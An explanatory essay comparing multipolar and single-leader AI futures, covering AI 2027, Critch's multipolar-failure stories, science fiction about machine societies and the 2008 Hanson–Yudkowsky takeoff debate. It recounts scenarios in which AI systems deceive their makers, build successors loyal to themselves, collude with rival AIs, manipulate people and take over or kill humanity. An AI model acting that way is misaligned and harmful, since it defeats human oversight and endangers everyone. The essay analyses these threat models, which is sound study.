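# AI futures with many competing systems and no decisive moment

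## What a multipolar AI future is and how it differs from the usual story

A multipolar AI future is one in which several AI systems, firms or states hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. In a unipolar future, one agent or organisation holds decisive power. Both this arrangement and the agent at its head are usually called a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can block any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

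A future with many AI systems can still be a singleton. Bostrom's examples of singletons include a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine, but also a democratic world republic containing an enormous variety of independent agents. A world can also be multipolar when one actor has a large lead. Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, counts a world as multipolar unless one actor can behave with impunity even when everyone else unites against it. By that standard, human civilisation has always been multipolar, even during America's "unipolar moment" after the Cold War.

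Much of the argument over which future to expect concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers measure its speed in different ways, and *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects the main ones. Bostrom measures how long it lasts. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses world output, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Separately, writers disagree about whether takeoff would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. The economist Robin Hanson expected growth fast enough to double the economy in months without any one project leaving the others behind.

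### The plot of *AI 2027*

Most well-known stories about advanced AI follow a "protagonist lab", a leading developer whose choices drive the plot. The best-known recent one is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander reworked the prose.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain builds AI that is good at AI research and uses each model to develop the next. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help. In February 2027 China steals the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2, and the American government starts working more closely with the company. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3,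 which codes better than any human. The copies only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress, because steps other than coding become bottlenecks. By September, with Agent-4, progress is about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI.

Agent-4 is also misaligned. It has its own goals and works against its makers, aiming to build a successor loyal to itself. Safety researchers compile circumstantial evidence of this in a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October. With the Chinese project two months behind, a committee of executives and government officials must then decide whether to continue or return to a weaker model.

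The AI Futures Project wrote an ending for each choice. In the "race" ending, officials deploy the AI throughout the government and the military, robots build an economy that can run without people, and the AI then kills humanity with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States pools its leading projects, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence serves the committee, which happens to use its power fairly well. China's AI, which is misaligned and weaker, cooperates in return for a share of deep space.

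The most widely read scenario of its kind has a single leading company partly because of how it was drafted. Lifland explained in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when drafting began in early 2024, and the authors assumed it would stay ahead. The race had become closer by the time they were nearly ready to publish, but they kept the single leader because changing it would have meant revising the whole text. Lifland now expects a close race and thinks the authors could have foreseen one from how computing power was spread among companies.

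### Four questions for any scenario

In a climax-free future, no single event or decision settles the outcome. Accounts of such futures contain no committee vote, and some contain no laboratory. Four questions show how they differ from the usual story: who or what is the grammatical subject, what determines the order of events, what counts as an ending, and does the text give dates and probabilities?

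The subjects of sentences in *AI 2027* are mostly OpenBrain, the White House, China and Agent-4, which all make decisions. In an account with no decisive moment, the subjects are more often wages, market shares, or the rules on who may sign a contract. This difference affects where readers look for a remedy, since a story about a bad committee encourages them to propose a better one.

In *AI 2027*, a chain of discoveries and decisions determines the order of events. China steals the model because it has become worth stealing, and the leak depends on an earlier memo. The scenario was written one period at a time, each following from the last, until it reached an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. In an economic account, a steady pressure such as competition determines the order, and several of the steps could change places without much effect on the result.

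*AI 2027* has two endings. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors wanted to see what success would look like, and feared that a single ending would make them seem surer than they were. They also tried to write a slowdown that would still work if alignment needed more than two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics believable. A story without a climax has to end at some other point, such as a threshold after which reversing the change is no longer practical, or simply the last year the author chose to describe. In either case, readers will find it harder to agree on whether the story came true.

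People often use one name for scenarios, forecasts and resolvable questions, but the three treat dates and probabilities differently. A scenario describes how the future might go, with or without a probability. A forecast attaches a probability and a date to a claim so that others can score it. A resolvable question has wording, a deadline and a source that let strangers agree on the answer. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, which nobody can check as written because the company is fictional. "Will any AI developer report revenue above $35 billion for calendar year 2026, in accounts published by 30 June 2027?" is close to a resolvable question, but "AI developer" still needs a definition.

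*AI 2027* is something between a scenario and a forecast. It states that its goal is predictive accuracy and dates its milestones to the month, so people have been able to grade it. Yet 2027 was only its authors' single most likely year, and their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

Lifland pointed out that each detail added to any scenario makes it more useful to argue with and less likely to be true. But choosing only the most likely event for each month produces a future that is too calm. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, it most likely won't happen in that month, yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three. Accounts without a climax are especially prone to this error, because a month-by-month best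 guess will leave out a climax whatever its real odds.

### One change told twice

In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch started from the idea of software that can manage a company. In his scenario, competing firms sell tools that analyse a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions, and managers find that the software can direct their staff without them.

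An invented story about one laboratory's choice might go like this. In March the leading laboratory finishes a model that can run a mid-sized company. Its safety team finds that the model hides losses from owners. A rival is weeks from launching something similar, and after two days of argument the board votes five to four to sell the model. A year later the model runs ten thousand companies, and their owners discover that they cannot dismiss it.

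In the economic version, firms gradually hand decisions to software under competitive pressure, and no single meeting settles the outcome. Six vendors sell much the same tool. Firms that let it set rotas and approve purchases cut their costs and take customers from firms that don't. Middle managers' pay stops rising and then falls. Banks begin offering better terms to borrowers with automated accounts. When one country allows software to sign contracts, business moves there and its neighbours loosen their own rules. After ten years, owners still have the right to overrule the software, but they lose money whenever they do.

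| | One laboratory's choice | Wages, market shares and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical subject | The laboratory, its board, the model | Firms in general, pay, loan terms, contract law |
| What orders events | A warning, then a meeting, then a vote | Cost advantage; the rules could loosen before or after pay falls |
| Ending | Owners cannot dismiss the model | No single moment; overruling the software becomes too expensive |
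| Dates and probabilities | A month, no probability | A rough span of years, no probability |

One changed vote would stop the first story, but in the second, a vendor that withdrew its product would just lose its customers to the other five. Critch treats the two styles of explanation as compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. He draws a different remedy from each. One is to give every agent strong preferences against pushing people aside, and the other is to reduce competitive pressure and build more cooperative ways of dealing. His own story, the production web, begins with "Someday," gives no probability, and continues until automated companies no longer need people.

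The economic account is easier to turn into a forecast because pay, market shares and changes in contract law leave public records, whereas a board's argument over a model may stay secret for years.

### Many actors, slow change and no decisive event

The number of AI developers, the pace of change and the way the outcome gets settled are separate questions. A world with many developers could still change quickly or reach a moment of crisis. The vocabulary makes these questions easy to confuse. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines takeoff as ending when an AI is capable enough to control the fate of civilisation, so a word about speed also includes a claim about power. Bales assumes a multipolar world and a humanly comprehensible pace of change as separate premises.

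A multipolar collapse can happen quickly without a single decisive moment. In one of Critch's stories, a fictional company gives away software for automated bargaining to promote its digital currency. Developers use it to build organisations that make deals and hold money without managers. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Construction of their mines and factories starts within six months. In the second year, factories that build more factories spread across the planet and use up what people need to live. The closest thing to a turning point is the release of the bargaining software, but another company could have made it instead.

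Critch's "flash war" has a clearer trigger: two countries each set a detection system to retaliate automatically, one system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, describes a milder scenario in which millions or billions of AI agents, each working exactly as intended, set off a cascade like a stock-market flash crash, but not limited to finance.

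A race with many competitors can still end in a decisive event. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld reworks *AI 2027* with a closer race. Two American rivals start 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain, and China is about six months behind. OpenBrain's Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, allies itself with the leading Chinese model, and later offers itself to governments around the world, more than a dozen of which begin using it. By December 2027, three AIs have negotiated a division of the whole future. The two misaligned AIs take three-quarters of space, the third keeps a quarter for the United States and its allies, and a jointly built AI running on most of the world's AI chips enforces the terms. Within a year, the crowded race has produced something close to Bostrom's singleton. Kokotajlo commented that the sequence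 felt a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

Slow change with many actors may also depend on a single event. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for a verified slowdown agreed by the major powers, and Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its description of several companies in several countries scaling up slowly, over perhaps a decade. That multipolar, gradual future depends on a treaty. Conversely, Bostrom allows that a singleton could form without anyone founding it, either because advanced cultures converge on the same values or because a self-enforcing moral code spreads until it is in everyone's interest to adopt it.

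### Reasons to expect each kind

The main argument for a unipolar future is that a lead in AI may compound. In August 2027 of the AI Futures Project's story *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AIs let it make 25 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress each month, while its Chinese rival's AIs let it make ten. At those rates, a small gap in time becomes a large gap in ability. The argument fails if diminishing returns set in early, or if the follower can copy what the leader finds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* puts this kind of AI self-improvement at the core of the danger and calls the race ending the only realistic path in the story. Politics could concentrate power even without a technical gap. Lifland observed that a government with a favourite company could probably help it crush competitors of nearly equal ability.

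Those who expect several powers doubt that ability will be so uneven. Hanson regards AI more as an input to the whole economy, like electricity, than as an invention that one project makes on a particular day. Computing power has also spread among companies, and at the start of 2026 Veld saw a few of them competing closely for the lead. A close contest is not necessarily safer, since Veld and Lifland both expect it to intensify racing. But companies under market pressure release their best systems sooner, so the public knows more about what AI can do. Lifland adds that rival centres of power can check one another.

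Whether to expect a decisive event is a separate judgement. One reason to expect one is that a few officials and executives may well face a real choice under time pressure. Another is that great shocks have remade institutions before, as when the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But some harms arise from the actions of many agents and have no acute moment. Bales's example is automation lowering wages and raising unemployment. He considers his account plausible enough to prepare for, but does not claim that it is the most probable future.

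Some of the disagreement is about how long a multipolar period would last. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and cited the long progression from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. He gave no date for this, while Bales's assumption covers only the coming decades, so both could be right.

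## Science fiction about societies of many machine minds, from the 1950s on

Novelists described worlds full of machine minds long before AI researchers wrote scenarios about them. Such worlds are hard to turn into stories because a plot usually needs a few characters and a crisis, while an economy has millions of participants and continues after any one crisis ends. The writer has to choose which part of the society to show and whose troubles to follow.

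The novelist Ursula K. Le Guin thought the difficulty came partly from a habit of storytelling. In *The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction* (1986), she took up Elizabeth Fisher's suggestion that the first cultural device was probably a container for gathered food rather than a weapon. Gathering supplied most of what prehistoric people ate in warm regions, but hunting mammoths made a better story. Le Guin admitted that it is hard to make a gripping tale out of picking one wild oat after another. She objected to the rules that hunting stories had left behind, which were that a narrative should fly like an arrow to its target, be about conflict, and have a hero. She thought a novel could instead be a bag that holds things in relation to one another. It might contain conflict, but its purpose would be "neither resolution nor stasis but continuing process". She thought the heroic form did particular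 damage in science fiction, where it led writers to present technology as either a triumph or an apocalypse.

Her description comes close to a future with no decisive moment. Most well-known fiction about machine societies is further from one, because it adds a crisis to a world that would work well without it.

### Rival factories in "Autofac"

Philip K. Dick published "Autofac" in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in November 1955. Satires of a leisurely life supported by machines were already common, and SF Encyclopedia lists examples from the 1920s and 1930s. Dick focused instead on the machines, automatic factories built to supply people during a war. After the war they keep producing consumer goods, using up more and more natural resources, and the survivors cannot make them stop.

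The survivors notice that factories in neighbouring cities scavenge for the same raw materials, and provoke a war between the factories. According to The World Dick Made's *Autofac*, a rival appears to destroy the Kansas City factory, but people discover it has begun making miniature copies of itself deep underground. The story ends with the wrecked factory shooting out a torrent of metal seeds. History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* suggests that John von Neumann's 1948 theory of self-reproducing automata may have influenced Dick.

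The machines in Dick's "Autofac" mine, manufacture, deliver and fight over ore, but they do not trade or govern, and none of them has decided to conquer anyone. Dick wrote in 1976 that he had been wondering whether fully automated factories might begin to show the survival instinct of living things. He put the plot among the humans, who have a plan, a battle and a nasty surprise, so the story has the arrow shape that Le Guin complained of, but the battle settles nothing. Rivalry between the factories gives people some leverage over them but no control, which is a reason to be cautious about hoping that competing AI powers will check one another. Critch later compared his own story of automated companies with it.

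### The Culture and its untypical edge

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began in 1987, describe a much friendlier arrangement. Banks told Jude Roberts in a 2010 interview that he had been imagining the Culture since at least the 1970s. He explained how it works in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), an essay the novelist Ken MacLeod posted online for him.

The Culture is a nine-thousand-year-old federation of some thirty trillion people, spread thinly across the galaxy. Very powerful AIs called Minds run its starships and many of its habitats. The largest ships carry millions of people, and Banks credits each ship with the abilities of at least a large state. Nobody lacks material goods, because machines too simple to be conscious do the manufacturing. The Culture has no laws, but any citizen, human or machine, can propose a vote on any issue. Everyone affected can take part, and an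 AI usually carries out the result. People who behave badly stop getting invited to parties, and a drone follows a murderer for life to prevent a second murder.

Humans can vote, but the Minds control nearly everything needed to carry out their decisions, so it is unclear how much power humans have. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Minds as governing the worlds where citizens live. Banks wrote that humans on a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen to them.

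Some of the Culture's politics works without any vote. Its citizens can change sex over the course of about a year. Banks reasoned that if society treated one sex better, more and more people would switch to it, and the growing imbalance would create pressure for reform. This process has no lawgiver or decisive moment, which would make it hard to dramatize in a novel.

Banks also argued that power would stay dispersed in space. A state on a planet can besiege a rebellious town, but a ship or space habitat must be almost self-sufficient, so it is harder to hold, and a state that destroys it loses its future output. Banks accepted that governments might crush many such rebellions, but thought the rebels needed to win only once. This assumes that rebels can keep trying, which a singleton would prevent, so the argument works only if control over space settlements stays imperfect.

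Independent ships may also end up behaving much alike. In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2017) recalls a friend who began explaining the Culture by describing the street dogs of Thailand. She said that dogs of any breed released there revert to one universal type within a couple of generations. Bostrom thought such convergence could produce a singleton, but the Culture shares its galaxy with a few dozen other major civilisations and cannot simply dictate to them.

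Banks's plots mostly involve Contact, the section of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, and its secret service, Special Circumstances. He warned that Contact is a very small part of the Culture and no more typical of it than an army is of a peaceful country. He said ordinary life there is so stable that readers might find it disappointing.

The Culture's ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight its great war against the Idirans, a rival civilisation. The minority declared itself neutral and split off, and many of its members never came back. The committee's vote in *AI 2027*, by contrast, binds everybody. Banks called the Culture's formation troubled and listed it among the stories he had not told, so he left out the period of most interest to anyone wondering how to reach such a society.

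### Software minds and Economics 2.0

Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) begins in 2975, when many of humanity's descendants are software. They live in "polises", communities of minds that share computing hardware. Other software minds use robot bodies, and some people are still biological. The groups mostly leave one another alone because they have little to fight over. The novel's crisis is a natural disaster that no mind caused or could have prevented. Two neutron stars merge, and the radiation devastates life on Earth. One polis then sends a thousand copies of itself to the stars, partly to find out why its physics had not predicted the disaster.

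In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), the danger comes from the economy. The novel combines nine stories published in *Asimov's Science Fiction* between June 2001 and December 2004, and follows three generations of one family through a change that ends with the dismantling of planets. At the start, the inventor Manfred Macx gets a call from uploaded brain scans of spiny lobsters that want to escape human interference (Glenn, 2022, *HADRON AGE SF (42)*).

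By Stross's second chapter, Manfred has more than sixteen thousand companies with no employees. Each has three other companies as directors and is a director of three more. A company runs a script, takes instructions from its directors and passes further instructions to the companies it directs. Some hold patents, while others appear only to direct other companies. Together they work on the problem that defeated Soviet-style planners, how to allocate resources across a whole economy, while trading normally with outside markets.

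Then somebody automates lawsuits. A new one arrives every sixteen seconds, or 5,400 a day, and some allege age discrimination by companies that have never employed anyone. A week of this would fill every court in the United States. Manfred is getting divorced, and when his wife's lawyer phones about one of the companies, he has never heard of it and has to look up which other companies own it. The scene is a joke, but it shows more clearly than most policy papers how hard it could be to find a responsible person in a network of automated firms.

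Later in the book, a system called Economics 2.0 replaces capitalism. According to a quotation in Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009), it replaces money with a baroque framework built on the desires and experiences of the participants. Humans cannot join in, as the literary scholar Marszalski explains in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (2021), because people who upload themselves can make copies and work faster but still think like people. Extensions that would let them take full advantage of the system break up their continuous consciousness and leave a log of bids and requests between software agents. One character says that a human can no more retrain for this economy than retrain as a seagull.

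No AI seizes power in this account. Each upgrade makes its user a better trader, and the trading eventually produces successors that have little use for people. The survivors call them the Vile Offspring and take refuge around Saturn. Stross gives this part of the story a conventional plot, in which Manfred's daughter Amber runs for the assembly on a promise to build a starship before the Offspring turn everyone into computing hardware.

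### A failing company and an invented encyclopedia

Ted Chiang worked on a far smaller scale in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010). Its machine minds are "digients", digital creatures that live in virtual worlds and learn much as young animals or children do. A company called Blue Gamma sells them as pets and hires a former zookeeper, Ana Alvarado, to help train them. The digients don't govern or fight anyone, and their survival depends on whether customers stay interested.

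Wolfe (2010), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang*, noted that the story covers more than a decade of changing fortunes and that commerce is so central that Chiang could have called it "The Lifecycle of Software Products". After Blue Gamma closes, a few owners keep their digients going. The digients' virtual world then loses its users, and their owners need money to move them to a newer one. The most painful choice in the book is whether to accept an offer from a firm that wants to sell digients as sexual partners. Gordon, in *Winsome Ghosts in the Machine*, sees the humans and the digients as caught in the same system, since both are in a sense the company's products and both are trying to keep some independence.

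Of these works, Chiang's comes closest to Le Guin's carrier bag model of fiction. It contains a hard decision, but one that affects only a handful of digients and does not change the software industry.

Orion's Arm has no central plot. It is a shared world that volunteers have been building online since 2000, mostly as an invented encyclopedia covering thousands of years of future history. Contributors have also set short stories in it, but none is the main one. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, uses it as the model for one type of AI future. In that future, people fail to give a superintelligent AI their own values, but the AI is neither hostile to them nor so indifferent that it destroys them. It leaves for another star, and humans, superintelligences and everything in between coexist by occupying different regions of space. In Orion's Arm itself, godlike AIs also rule empires with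 human subjects. Borretti calls his version lucky. Peace depends on what the strongest minds want, and the weaker ones cannot enforce it.

### Devices that replace a climax

Several of these writers skip ahead in time. *Accelerando* often jumps a decade or so between chapters, and Chiang uses sentences such as "Another year passes." Fantasy Literature's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects by Ted Chiang* complained that these transitions were clumsy and that the idea needed a full novel. They are clumsy because, when change comes from a market slowly losing interest, there is often no scene to write. Much of the economic change happens in these gaps, so the reader sees the results without the intermediate steps that an economist would want to check.

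Another device is to set a small personal story against a large background. A divorce, a romance between colleagues or a quarrel between mother and daughter gives the reader an ending, even though the economy around it carries on. Banks's secret agents serve the same purpose on a larger scale.

Invented documents let a writer describe the background directly. *Accelerando* interrupts its plot with bulletins that begin "Welcome to" and name a decade or a stage of technological change. One compares the processing power of the world's newborn babies with that of its new microchips, and predicts that in ten months machines will account for most of the processing power being added. Like later economic accounts of AI, the bulletins are about things such as birth rates, viruses and copyright talks. An invented encyclopedia can depart further from a plot, since its entries need no order and it needs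 no ending. *The Age of Em*, a 2016 study of an economy of brain emulations, has no characters.

Le Guin would probably not have minded the crises in these books, because her carrier bag theory of fiction left room for conflict. A better test is whether the crisis decides what becomes of the society, and in these books it is a climax only for the characters. In "Autofac" the battle fails to stop the factories, and in *Accelerando* an election on Saturn cannot change what the Offspring are. The Culture survives its war and becomes peaceful again.

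### What fiction can and cannot show

A fiction writer has to settle practical details that a scenario can leave vague, such as who signs for a company without staff or who pays for a digital pet's server after the maker goes bankrupt. Readers can then check whether the answers are consistent. In Stross's *Accelerando*, Amber explains that advanced civilisations stay near their own star because anyone who leaves loses access to the fast, dense network at home. One objection, raised in the discussion under the LessWrong post *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story*, is that even traders who care only about the next instant could hold a contract whose value depends on another contract an instant later, and so on, until the last contract gives a claim on a distant star. The star would then have a price today, which would give somebody a reason to go there. The post itself objects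 that a single expansionist group would be enough to endanger the human refuges. The novel's specific detail prompted both of these useful criticisms of its economic theory.

These stories don't show how likely such a world is. Stross's bulletin gives the number of births worldwide as forty-five thousand a day, when the real figure was above three hundred thousand. The error doesn't harm the novel, but it shows how easily readers can mistake a precise number in fiction for research. Lifland's warning about added detail applies to novels too, because vivid detail makes a future feel more probable than it is. The LessWrong post points out that Stross was not pushing a political outcome, but that wanting a good story that humans could follow was still a source of bias.

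The second bias, that a story people can follow usually needs people in it, affects the most important fact in *Accelerando*, which is whether humanity survives. The post described the book as about as optimistic as a world of many competing AIs could plausibly be, and expressed doubt that humans would really survive as well as they seem to. Stross replied in the comments that they don't. He explained that the narrator is the family's robot cat, a superhuman AI that has learned that people are easier to manipulate when it looks like a pet, and that the human "survivors" of the last chapter are simulations it runs for its own reasons.

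Stross did not defend the novel as a prediction either. He called present-day AI a hype bubble that he was pretty certain would burst within months, and said he was working on a novel with no singularity. Another commenter asked him to restate the bubble claim as a testable prediction, perhaps by giving a probability for Nvidia's share price in six months.

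## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008: an economy or an agent

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether AI would become powerful suddenly and in one place. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the word FOOM for a fast, local takeoff in which one AI improves itself far past everything else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts, along with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. It also includes a transcript of their June 2011 debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, about whether the first to develop self-improving AI would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had.

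Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century, and that somebody should work out how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go, without warning, from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### Hanson's case: many small innovations

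Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that wants millions from a venture capitalist. It has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of a small team improving its own tools was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, then led a skilled team that tried it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If self-improvement could carry a small group past the rest of the world, Engelbart's team was well placed to do it. But its tools did not make it radically productive, even at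 improving those tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped the team much, because tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He gave the general argument in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008). A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one part improves the tractor only slightly. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve most smoothly. By this reasoning, even radical nanotechnology would do little more than lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was under 10% of American GDP. Labour is the exception, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Machines that could do most mental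 work would therefore relieve a shortage that affects every industry.

Hanson therefore also expected an enormous speed-up, driven by huge numbers of machines doing human jobs at a falling price. His forecast did not depend on how quickly the machines became more intelligent.

Hanson also listed what makes the leader in any competition more or less dominant. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when past wins make the next one easier. It shrinks when firms buy from one another, because the winner's suppliers also gain, and when information leaks, because rivals copy the best design. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the first farmers and industrialists left much more room for followers. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become leakier. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added a factor he called recursivity, the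 speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own progress. Hanson was not sure he understood it, and much of the debate was about how important it was.

### The growth-mode model

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides two million years of world output into a few eras, each with its own steady doubling time. The data come mainly from the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated output in the distant past from population, since most people then lived near subsistence. In Hanson's interpretation, a new way of growing starts as a small sector inside the old economy and grows at a steady, faster rate until it dominates.

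In Hanson's preferred model, total output is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x is the output of the old mode and y is the output of the new one. When a is 1, the two add up. The switch is sudden when a is large and very gradual when a is close to zero. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which helped farming as much as it replaced it.

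| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | more than 9.2 so far |

The first speed-up is relative to the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

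To extrapolate, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of these three. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 330 weeks) by 250 gives a new doubling time of 1.3 weeks, and dividing by 145 gives 2.3 weeks. The date is harder to estimate. Industry had already lasted for more doublings than hunting or farming, so on that measure the next mode was overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode would arrive in 2072.

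These figures are less certain than they look. Nobody has observed a doubling time of 6.3 years. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, which he took to be the middle of a long transition. The model puts the midpoint at 2020, when its formula implies a doubling time of about 12.5 years, but according to David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

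Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds four exponentials. Its average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for the one he preferred, but its estimates of the next doubling time range from under three weeks to four years. When he used only data up to 1900, the simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. His 2008 article starts from a doubling time of 15 years and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, and mistakenly concludes that the economy would double in a week to a month. The division gives three weeks to three months.

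Roodman fits the same kind of data without dividing it into eras. In his model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, as s·yᴮ, where y is world output. If B is above zero, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population in 1960, and their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman adds random shocks, estimates B at 0.55 and gets a median explosion year of 2047. He thinks the result suggests that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth imply, though he does not take the infinity literally.

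The two models differ on whether history moved in steps or along one curve. Both describe only the world total, so neither shows whether one firm or one AI would get ahead of the others.

### Yudkowsky's case: gains that feed back into one mind

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was graphing the wrong thing. He saw history as a series of processes that search for good designs. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not change how natural selection works. Scientists build on earlier science, but with much the same brains as the first farmers. In both cases, the products improve while the process that makes them stays almost the same. A few innovations, such as sex and writing, changed the process slightly, and progress was faster afterwards.

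An AI that understood its own code would remove this separation, because whatever made it a better designer would also make it better at redesigning itself. Yudkowsky compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance the labourer covers grows linearly. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. Human science has been accelerating even with unchanged brains, so Yudkowsky expected a steeper curve once the researcher improved too. A weak AI would gain nothing from trying to redesign itself, just as a chimpanzee could not usefully rewrite its own brain. He therefore predicted that the curve would stay flat until the AI passed some threshold, then rise explosively.

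Yudkowsky's best illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The team stacked graphite and uranium in layers, and k passed 1 with the 57th layer. At a k of 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Without Fermi's calculations, somebody judging by the first 56 layers would have expected nothing special from one more. Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was inexact, since a reactor repeats the same reaction while an AI must find a new improvement each time.

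In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the technical report that closes the book, Yudkowsky (2013) turned this into a question about returns on reinvested cognition. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which lets it do more thinking. What happens next depends on how much more thinking it gains.

A simple equation shows why. Suppose ability I grows at the rate c·Iᵖ. If p is below 1, ability grows by a smaller percentage each year. If p is exactly 1, the percentage stays constant, which is exponential growth. If p is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, as in Roodman's model of the world economy. Yudkowsky did not claim to know the true curve. He asked each side to write down its own and to say which curves were already inconsistent with historical evidence such as human evolution, Moore's Law (the regular doubling of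 computing power) and the progress of chess programs.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns do not diminish quickly was human evolution. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same architecture, yet people can do vastly more. Natural selection did not seem to take exponentially longer for each step between them. Hanson asked whether any published work supported this, and Yudkowsky did not know of any.

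Hanson also found the mathematics unpersuasive. In real economies dozens of factors speed one another up, and together they usually produce ordinary exponential growth. A model can show growth going to infinity if it includes only two factors that reinforce each other and leaves out diminishing returns. The equation also applies equally well to one machine and to a million firms trading with one another, so even if feedback might make growth explosive, something else has to keep that growth within one system.

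### What one project could keep to itself

By December, Hanson had decided that locality was "the real sticking point". He distinguished an AI's content, the many small, separable things it knows, from its architecture, the basic design that is hardest to change piece by piece. If AIs improve mainly by gathering content and most developers follow common standards, developers can sell one another what their systems have learned. The whole AI sector might then grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead.

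Yudkowsky replied that AI in 2008 did not work like this. Programs could share raw data, but he saw no trade in what they had learned from it, because their designs were too different. Cheaper computing would make trade less necessary, since each project could repeat the learning itself. The same barrier applied to improvements in design. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could adapt the change for another AI written differently, so the gains would stay local and compound there. Hanson thought that AIs that managed to share would win precisely because sharing was difficult. Both arguments depend on how similar advanced AI systems turn out to be, which could not be checked in 2008 because no such systems existed.

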